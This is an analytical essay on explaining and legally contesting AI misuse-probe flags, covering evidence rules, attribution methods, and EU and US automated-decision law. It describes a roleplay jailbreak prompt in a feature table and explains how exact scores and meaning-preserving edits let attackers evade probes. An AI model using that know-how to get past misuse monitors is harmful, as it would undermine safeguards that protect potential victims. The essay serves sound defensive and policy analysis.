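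In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman on trial for using methamphetamine wanted to present a polygraph test that supported his denial. A military rule banned all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one, mainly because scientists did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Some studies put their accuracy at about 87%, others at little better than chance. The government used polygraphs to screen staff, but the Court replied that uses outside court had less severe consequences than evidence in a criminal trial. A company could similarly defend using probe readings to refuse requests, but not to ban users, because a ban has more severe consequences.

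Screening has its own problems, as the US National Research Council showed in a 2003 report on polygraphs. It imagined a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is the same measure as an AUROC of 0.90, for 10,000 employees who include ten spies:

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Other employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
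| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. Comparing probes with polygraphs is partly unfair because probes can work with far fewer false alarms per exchange, although the Council counted people rather than exchanges.

The Daubert factors apply to expert testimony, which leaves a gap when a witness who is not testifying as an expert presents a machine's output. Jeffrey Bellin writes in an article abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The same gap could let an employee testify that "the system flagged this account."

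A federal advisory committee proposed a new Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated output. (The polygraph ban in Scheffer was also called Rule 707, but it belongs to the separate military rules.) The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). In May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward yet and revised the text instead (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the revised draft, anyone offering AI output as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance.

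Bellin writes that the federal proposal "did not survive" the comment period, but the committee kept the revised draft for further study and would have to publish it for comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

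Bellin would solve the problem with the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. He wants to extend it to statements by AI, with exceptions for those that courts should admit. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. It is also unclear whether Bellin's definition would cover a probe reading, which is a number and resembles a thermometer's output more than a statement.

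Although Rule 707 isn't in force, the committee's draft note lists useful checks for a judge. One is whether the training data represent the population in the case. A probe trained on Standard American English might fail this check for someone who writes in another dialect. Another is whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A test on short prompts would be weak evidence that a flag on a 900,000-token codebase is reliable. A judge can also check what records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce its output, which for a probe requires the exact model version and the original reading. Finally, a judge can check whether the other side and independent evaluators have had access to the system. An outside expert would need the probe's weights and the model's activations, which normally only the company has.

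The draft note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. It advises judges to find in most cases that such a system hasn't been shown to be reliable, although validation studies with a low error rate can overcome this. Judge Sullivan, a committee member, said in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* that a system may be reliable even if no witness can explain how it learns, but that courts can't then examine it in the traditional way. An expert could explain a linear probe's formula to a jury in a few minutes. It would be much harder to explain why the model's activations in a particular conversation produced a high score, so a company would probably have to rely on the probe's measured error rates.

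## What can be explained to the person affected

A judge may accept that a probe is reliable because its error rate is low, but a blocked user can't learn from that rate what happened in their case. The user may want to correct a misunderstanding, avoid another block or challenge the rule. They need different information for each, although people call all of it an explanation.

Suppose a penetration tester asks about a client's network, and the message gets a probe reading of 0.93 and a refusal. The company could explain how the system works: a classifier scores the model's activations, and a score above a threshold stops the reply. It could explain why the probe flagged this message, perhaps because a pasted script raised the score. It could tell the tester what change would have avoided the flag, such as leaving out the script. Or it could justify blocking such requests from everyone.

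A true answer to one of these questions can mislead someone asking another. If the tester's request falls within Anthropic's safety margin on Fable 5, "your message resembled an attack" is true, but it leaves out the company's decision to refuse such messages even when they are probably harmless. No analysis of the activations can justify that decision, because people made it when they chose the threshold. The tester can argue against the decision only if the company discloses it.

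### Splitting a reading between words

For the simplest probes, we can calculate exactly how much of a reading comes from each position in the text. Kramár and colleagues describe a linear probe that averages over all n tokens. If x_j is the activation at token j, the logit is

logit = (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b

Each token contributes (w · x_j)/n, and these contributions and the offset b add up exactly to the logit. In this invented example, each word is one token and b is −1. The last two columns show what happens when the user writes "start" instead of "kill":

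| Token | w · x_j | Contribution | w · x_j with "start" | Contribution with "start" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| kill / start | 6 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| a | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| process | 7 | 1.4 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Total | 18 | 3.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Logit (total contribution − 1) | | 2.6 | | −1.4 |
| Reading | | 0.93 | | 0.20 |

The largest contribution comes from the harmless word "process". The activation there also reflects the earlier words, including "kill".

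A token's contribution shows where in the text the score arises, which is not the same as the effect of that word. Replacing "kill" lowers the reading to 0.20, because the activations at "a" and "process" change as well. The contribution of "kill" is only 1.2, and subtracting it would leave a logit of 1.4 and a reading of 0.80, so a user might conclude that the word hardly mattered. A company that highlighted the word with the largest contribution would direct the user to the wrong word, even though its arithmetic was correct.

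The contributions also depend on the baseline the company chooses. The formula compares each activation with a list of zeros, which ordinary text doesn't produce. The company could instead compare it with the average activation for tokens in harmless texts. If w · x averages −1 for those tokens, the contribution of "How" to the logit changes from 0 to 0.2.

Other probe designs make the split harder to interpret. In an attention probe, changing one word can alter the weight of every other token. A probe that uses the highest ten-token average at least identifies a passage, but the other passages get no credit, even if one scored almost as high. If the two highest passages have logits of 4.0 and 3.9, deleting the first hardly changes the reading. Where a text classifier also contributes to the final score, as in Anthropic's weapons-screening system, a company would have to explain that classifier's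 part too.

The probe in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses only the activation at the marker that ends the user's message. Splitting its reading by token is useless, because the split would assign the entire reading to that formatting marker even though the activation reflects the whole prompt.

### Naming the concepts behind a flag

Fomin tried to explain flags by concepts instead of words, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, it converts the 4,096 numbers in an activation into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a typical token. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, and label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

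Fomin trained a classifier on these features. Each feature contributes its activation times its weight in the classifier. In his worked example, a user asks the model to play an AI from a parallel universe without restrictions and to explain how to make "energetic materials". The classifier gave this prompt a score of 0.896. These were the ten largest contributions:

| Label of the feature | Contribution to the logit |
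|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.05 |
| Chemicals or explosives | 3.16 |
| Robot or persona roleplay | 3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | 2.50 |
| Inappropriate content with minors | 2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 2.27 |
| Multilingual text | 2.27 |

Several of the ten labels describe the prompt well, but four don't fit, because the prompt is in plain English and doesn't mention minors. Those four supply about 30% of the total. A label summarises the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the feature for minors was only weakly active here. If a company sent this list to the user, it would be accusing them of something that isn't in their message.

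The list also leaves out nearly everything in the user's favour. The ten contributions add up to 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of only about 2.2, so by Fomin's formula the remaining features and the offset must have subtracted about 57.5. Each of the ten contributions is larger than the final logit. Removing any one of them, even "garbled characters", would therefore have brought the score below the threshold of 0.5, so no single feature can be given as the reason for the flag.

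Some features had large weights only because of how Fomin's training data was put together. He combined 18 public collections, most of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. To find such shortcuts, he left out each collection in turn, retrained the classifier and calculated

retention = lowest value of (weight without one collection / weight with all collections)

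He called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. With other cut-offs, the share for Llama ranged from 14% to 56%. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single collection was missing.

Fomin then multiplied each contribution by the feature's retention, which moves shortcuts down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of the 1,000 prompts he tested. The new lists are less faithful to the decision, though they may look more sensible, because the classifier did use the shortcuts when it scored the message. If it flagged someone because their email had the same layout as the emails in a collection of attacks, the person would need to know that to contest the flag, but the adjusted list would rank the layout lower.

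Feature lists may also describe a different classifier from the one that made the decision. On Llama, Fomin's feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.838 on unseen collections, compared with 0.912 for a probe on the raw activations, so a company would be tempted to use the probe for decisions and the features for explanations. On one collection, made up mostly of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the probe was right 63% of the time and the feature-based classifier 26%. The feature-based classifier can't explain flags that it would not have raised. On Gemma, it was more accurate than the probe overall, so a company could use it for both purposes there.

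Fomin cautions that the contributions are not causal interventions on the language model, and he leaves it to future work to test whether people find the rankings useful.

### Explanations that a company can test

The easiest explanation to check is a counterfactual edit, a changed version of the message that would not have been flagged. In the invented example, writing "start" instead of "kill" is such an edit. To check it, the company runs the edited message through the whole system, including any second classifier, and sees whether it is still flagged.

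Many edits can remove the same flag, and what each one shows depends on whether it keeps the request's meaning. Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing harmless requests removed most of the false flags on them. If a paraphrase alone lowers a user's reading, the user has good reason to object, since the content evidently did not raise it. If the reading stays high through several paraphrases and falls only when the request for attack code is removed, the flag probably depends on the content. A company should try both kinds of edit before telling a user why the probe flagged them.

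It could also show the user similar examples from the training data. For a linear probe trained by logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, the weights are themselves a sum over the training examples:

w = C Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i

Here x_i is the activation for example i, y_i is its label (1 or 0), p_i is the trained probe's reading for that example, and C is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The logit for a new message x is therefore exactly the sum of one term per training example, C (y_i − p_i)(x_i · x), plus the offset. Examples with larger errors get more weight, so the training example that looks most like the user's message may have little influence on the logit.

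Retraining the probe without certain training examples shows whether they affected the reading. Fomin's procedure did this with whole collections of examples. Removing just one of the 105,000 examples in his dataset will rarely make a visible difference, so telling someone "your message resembles this one" usually illustrates the reading rather than identifying its cause. Some examples would also be too private or too dangerous to show.

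Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. The model that writes the description can fill gaps with plausible guesses, and its errors are hard to notice because the description reads like a reason. Even an accurate description of what an activation contains doesn't identify which part of it the probe's weights respond to. To confirm that the description explains the reading, the company would have to change whatever the description mentions and check that the reading changes too.

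### What European and American law requires

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

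The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Whether a probe reading counts as such a decision depends partly on the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment. The court later held that the right, where it applies, covers both the mechanism and the result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, give their side, and contest the decision.

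The court ruled that a company can't comply by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company either. For a profile like the customer's, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

"A probe scored your message 0.93" would fail this test because it leaves out what the probe looks for, which text it scored and whether the account's history counted. Sending the user w and b would also fail, although those numbers define the probe completely. In a better notice, the company could tell the tester that an automated system checks conversations for help with cyberattacks, that it stopped the reply because of the pasted script, that account history played no part, and that it would have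 allowed the same question without the script. The company would have to run the question without the script first to know that the last statement is true.

Because the judgment uses the word "actually", the faithfulness of an explanation is a legal matter. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting didn't explain the result that led to the refusal, and the court said that if the real profiling differed, the company had to explain that. An explanation of a flag has a similar defect if it omits the probe's shortcuts or comes from a different classifier.

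A company may still have to give the user the probe reading, as personal data rather than as an explanation. The court said that if Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile behind the refusal, the customer could obtain it through her right of access. By the same reasoning, a user could ask for a reading that the company has stored with their account.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, the right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and is based on a high-risk system listed in the Act.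 The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams.

The list doesn't include general misuse detection by a chatbot company, so Article 86 usually won't help a banned user. It could help a student if a university used a probe to detect cheating in an exam. A score of 0.93 would be an inadequate explanation, because the student still wouldn't know whether the score alone decided the case or an examiner also looked at the answers. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article as covering any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision, so on their reading the student would keep the right to an explanation even if an examiner was involved.

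The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. In July 2026 the European Union postponed many rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, so it has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover any. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

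Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece by the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Article 86 doesn't specify what a company must disclose. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to Article 86, in which case the standard from Dun & Bradstreet would apply too.

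American law has no general equivalent, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons if the applicant asks. Under the regulation, it is expressly insufficient to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a score of "0.93" would not be enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The duty to give specific reasons would remain even if the Bureau withdrew that guidance, because it is in the regulation itself.

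These rules cover credit, not chatbot accounts, but they are a useful comparison. Under the official commentary, when a lender relies on a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors the system actually scored. A traditional credit score uses named factors, such as income or late payments, whereas a probe uses thousands of unnamed numbers, and any name for them comes from further analysis that may be wrong.

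### The case for secrecy

Companies have a serious reason to say little, because attackers can use an explanation to get past the probe. Exact readings help attackers most. If an edit lowers a reading from 0.93 to 0.88, the system still blocks the request, but the attacker learns that the edit helped and can continue in the same direction. A plain refusal would not reveal this. A wrongly blocked user gains almost nothing from the number, so a bare score is a particularly bad thing to disclose.

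A company can tell the user the category of the flag, like the one Anthropic attaches to refusals for developers, without giving away much. A user who was working on something else can learn from the word "cybersecurity" what the system mistook it for, and the word doesn't help an attacker who asked for ransomware. The category alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR where it applies, because it doesn't identify the data behind the decision. But the company can also say which message or document led to the flag and whether earlier flags counted, without revealing how to reword a request to avoid being flagged.

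Counterfactual edits need more care. A company can safely tell a user, "We would have answered without the request for working attack code," because an attacker who follows the advice no longer gets the code. An edit that keeps a request's meaning but stops the probe from flagging it is the best evidence that the probe reacted to wording, but it also shows attackers how to evade the probe. A company can reasonably leave such edits out of a notice to the user, provided that an independent reviewer can see them.

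How much secrecy a company can justify also depends on what it did to the user. A user who is refused one answer can often try again if told only the category of the problem, but someone who loses an account needs enough detail to respond to an accusation about particular messages. A banned attacker could open another account and use that detail to evade detection, but this risk is a weaker reason to withhold the messages themselves, because the attacker already has them.

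Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and a probe's weights could well qualify. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company which considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The ruling was incompatible with an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

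The same procedure applies when an explanation involves other people's data. An expert in the Vienna proceedings proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the customer, so that she could check her own score. For a probe, an authority could compare the complainant's reading with readings for similar messages from other users, without showing the complainant those messages.

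The judgment concerned trade secrets and third parties' data, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company fears that an explanation would help people evade detection. The company could argue that giving detailed reasons would endanger the victims of future attacks, since the right of access must not harm other people's rights. But the court repeated that such concerns should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

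An authority can check the company's explanation only if it can run the message through the original system with and without the disputed passage. If it had only a printout of the weights, it could check the explanation no better than the user can.

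## When the law treats a score as a decision

A user's right to an explanation under the GDPR is strongest when Article 22 applies. That article restricts decisions a company makes about people without human involvement, if the effects are serious enough. The GDPR's examples are recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusal of online credit applications, so lawyers have to work out how Article 22 applies to a chatbot that refuses a message or closes an account.

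### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision about a person, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The automated processing can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone such as their reliability, interests or behaviour.

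The leading judgment on these conditions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it made no decisions, because only its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

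The court held that the score could itself be the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The calculation was profiling, so it was automated. The effect on the woman was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

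Under a narrower reading, in which only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

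Some lawyers doubt that a score is a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this case. The same score could therefore be a decision when one lender follows it automatically, but only information when another weighs it against other evidence.

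### A probe inside a cascade

SCHUFA involved two companies, but in Anthropic's weapons-screening system a single company runs the probe and the second classifier and issues the refusal. Such a refusal is automated even without relying on the SCHUFA judgment, because no person takes part at any stage. The first-stage escalation is probably not itself a decision, because nearly all escalated exchanges are still allowed.

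The judgment matters more when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 accounts and reviewers ban 990 of them. The reviewers are acting like the lenders, who refused almost every applicant with a low score, and a court could find that the probe reading was the real decision. If the reviewers ban only 300, the reading mainly determined which accounts they looked at.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers follow the reading, because the flags may be right. To test whether they do, the company could give reviewers some of the flagged conversations without the reading, mixed with others the probe had not flagged. If they reach the same conclusions as colleagues who saw the reading, the reading probably isn't determining the result.

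SCHUFA also matters when one company produces a reading and another acts on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. An AI developer that sold misuse readings to other businesses could come under Article 22 even if it never blocked anyone itself.

### Four cases

The three conditions give different results for different actions:

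| Case | A decision about a person? | Solely automated? | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refused message | Arguable, since the probe scores a text | Yes | Usually not |
| Routing to a weaker model | Arguable, but more likely if account history counts | Yes | Usually not |
| Loss of a paid account used for work | Yes | Yes, unless someone meaningfully reviews the case first | Very probably |
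| A bank's fraud hold based on a model's reading | Yes, and the reading may be one too | Yes, if the hold follows automatically | Probably, depending on its length and the sum |

A company that refused a user's message would argue that the probe evaluated a text and not a person. It could cite the GDPR's recital 71, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the regulation, which describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The user's lawyer could reply that the court reads "decision" broadly and that a misuse reading is a prediction about behaviour. The user would probably still lose, because missing one answer is much less serious than being turned down for a loan or a job.

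A long series of refusals, like the biologist's, is a harder case, because Article 22 doesn't specify whether to count the refusals separately. The user has a better argument if the refusals all result from one setting on the account, because that setting looks like a single continuing decision.

Routing a user to a weaker model usually affects them less than a refusal, since they still get an answer. However, if one of Anthropic's "account trust signals" caused two users who sent the same words to get models of different strength, the company could hardly claim that it had evaluated only the text.

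Closing a paid account ends a contract, which is arguably a legal effect. The argument that the user can subscribe to a competitor's service is weak if they lose client files, past conversations and a tool their work depends on. Article 22 probably applies, so the dispute would be about whether one of its exceptions does too.

The company would probably say that automated bans are necessary to perform its contracts with users. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours a day. That volume is a good argument for automating bans on mass sign-ups by fake users, but a much weaker one for automating bans on long-standing paying customers, because there are presumably far fewer of those bans and each does more damage if it is wrong.

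Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service" as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so a company that cites the recital would still have to name such a law. Explicit consent is no easier to show, since a user who accepts general terms of service has probably not explicitly agreed to automated bans.

The bank's fraud hold is closest to the SCHUFA case. Suppose an AI company scores messages from a bank's customers, and the bank freezes payments whenever the reading is above 0.9. Because the bank draws strongly on the reading, both companies may be making a decision, and each would need an exception. The bank is more likely than the AI company to find a law that authorises its part. If the bank runs the model itself, only one company is involved and the judgment adds little.

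Lawyers could also disagree about how serious the effect of the hold is. A small transfer that arrives an hour late is an inconvenience, but being unable to pay rent for a week is at least as serious as being refused a loan.

### What counts as human involvement

The GDPR doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. It can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can be a safeguard that the law requires. In either role, the review must be more than "a token gesture".

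The legal effect of human review depends on when it happens. A ban may fall outside Article 22 if a reviewer reads the conversation first and can prevent the ban. If a reviewer looks only after the user complains, the ban was still solely automated, although the review may provide the human intervention that the article requires.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines the test in more detail. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026.

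Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* sets out California's three-part test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

Colorado has the most demanding requirements for human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations and the principal factors behind it.

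A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.93 and confirms a ban within seconds would fail all these tests. To pass, the reviewer would have to read the conversation and know how often the probe wrongly flags people in similar work. Colorado's requirement to understand the principal factors is especially hard to meet with a probe, because the words or concepts that appear to explain a reading may not be what raised it.

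In the UK and California, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision. Colorado's law applies whenever a system's output materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it, and the affected person has a right to human review afterwards.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments under the name Digital Omnibus, one to the AI Act and one to a group of laws that includes the GDPR. Only the AI Act amendments had become law by the summer of 2026. They postponed many of the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. They do not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

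Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help a company that is unsure whether it may use such data to check a probe for unequal errors between ethnic groups.

The other proposal would rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the Commission's wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would greatly weaken the argument that an AI company should have a person review bans on paying customers.

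Governments were still negotiating the legal changes in June 2026. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council, which represents the member states, was cutting them back and leaving more of the interpretation to regulators. Until an amendment passes, the SCHUFA judgment applies to Article 22 as it stands.

### Which uses of probes are high-risk

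The AI Act classifies systems by what people use them for, so the same probe can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the high-risk areas. An employer that used a probe to score its staff's chatbot conversations and evaluate their conduct would probably be using a high-risk system, as would a lender that used one to assess whether applicants could repay a loan.

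The bank's fraud hold is not on the list, and neither is an AI company's own misuse screening. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the hold because the article's scope depends on the effect of the decision, not on a list of uses.

Some uses are hard to classify. For example, a university could run a general misuse probe on a chatbot it provides to students and later use the flags as evidence of cheating. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

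### Readings as personal data

The GDPR protects any information that relates to an identifiable person, including predictions that may be wrong. A reading that a company stores with a user's account is therefore personal data, unlike a reading for a test prompt that a researcher invented. If the company removes the account name but keeps the conversation, the reading may still be personal data, because people often mention their employer, town or family.

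When a score counts as a decision, other duties also apply. Personal data must be accurate, and under recital 71, companies should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and minimise the risk of errors. A company that kept a threshold after a model update without measuring the new false positive rate would have trouble showing that it had complied.

Data covered by Article 9 get stronger protection. These are data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company can't base a solely automated significant decision on such data, even one necessary for a contract, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

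An inference can count as protected data. In a 2022 case about declarations by Lithuanian officials, the Court of Justice held that the name of someone's partner was protected because it could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

A probe that labels a user as Asian because they asked about miso soup produces specially protected data, even if the label is false. Age, gender, education and socioeconomic status are not specially protected, so only the ordinary rules apply to probes for those traits. A reading for suicide risk is very probably health data, which is specially protected. A reading for cyberattacks isn't specially protected even if the model's activations also contain traces of the user's ethnicity, because the reading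 doesn't reveal those traces.

Sensitive information in a conversation can cause a dispute about the basis for a decision. Suppose a user mentions their depression in a message that the probe flags for apparent misuse. The company would say it based the decision on the apparent misuse. The user could reply that the probe processed the whole message, including the health information. UK law makes the user's argument easier, because its restriction covers decisions based "entirely or partly" on processing sensitive data. To resolve the dispute, the company would have to run the message through the probe again without the sentence about depression.

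### The UK, California and Colorado

| | Decisions covered | Main rights | Does losing a chatbot account count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Significant decisions that are solely automated | No such decision without an exception, then human intervention and a chance to contest it | Yes, if the effect is serious enough |
| UK | The same | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Yes, if the effect is serious enough |
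| California | Decisions without human involvement on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, an opt-out | No |
| Colorado | Decisions in similar fields, plus insurance and essential government services, that a system materially influences | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review | No |

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards, which does not apply to earlier decisions. A British user who loses an important account can still demand human intervention, but the company no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law to automate the ban.

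Two restrictions remain, one on sensitive data and one on companies that process data under Article 6(1)(ea), a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime. An AI company might want to use that basis to detect cyberattacks, but then it could not make significant decisions by solely automated means. It would need a different legal basis, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, to keep its bans automated.

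California's rules apply to technology that uses personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. *FSOR Appendix B*, from the state's privacy agency (CPPA), confirms that the main duties apply only when a business uses the technology for a significant decision. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that people can then see details of how the technology was used and, in certain contexts, opt out.

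California's list of significant decisions does not include access to a chatbot. A freelancer could argue that they lost work because they lost their account, but the AI company made a decision about the account, not about a job. The bank's fraud hold is more likely to be covered because it can stop a customer from using a bank account or transferring money. If a trained employee properly reviews the hold before it takes effect, the rules don't apply.

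In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the state's earlier AI Act before that act had taken effect. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, when California's duties also begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) says the two states have "vastly different thresholds".

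Colorado's law has a lower threshold where it applies. A score materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, so the law would still cover a bank employee's decision to close an account partly because of a reading. But the law has broad exclusions. Access to a chatbot is not a covered field, and the definition of a consequential decision excludes content moderation and activities relating to cybersecurity technology.

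Whether the law covers the fraud hold is less clear. Banking is a covered field, but the law excludes activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention, "including" identity checks and controls that other laws require. A bank would read this as excluding all fraud detection. A customer's lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only detection, not a later decision to close the account.

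The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as an example of a decision that a bank must disclose. The August draft would also require companies to disclose any risk score that was a principal reason for the decision, along with the personal data behind it. However, the statute gives people no right to correct a score or prediction, so a customer could correct a wrong employer in the bank's records but not the 0.93 score that resulted from it.

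These regulations may still change. The state published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and must adopt final rules by 1 January. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that parts of the new draft went beyond the statute. He asked the state to narrow a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision.

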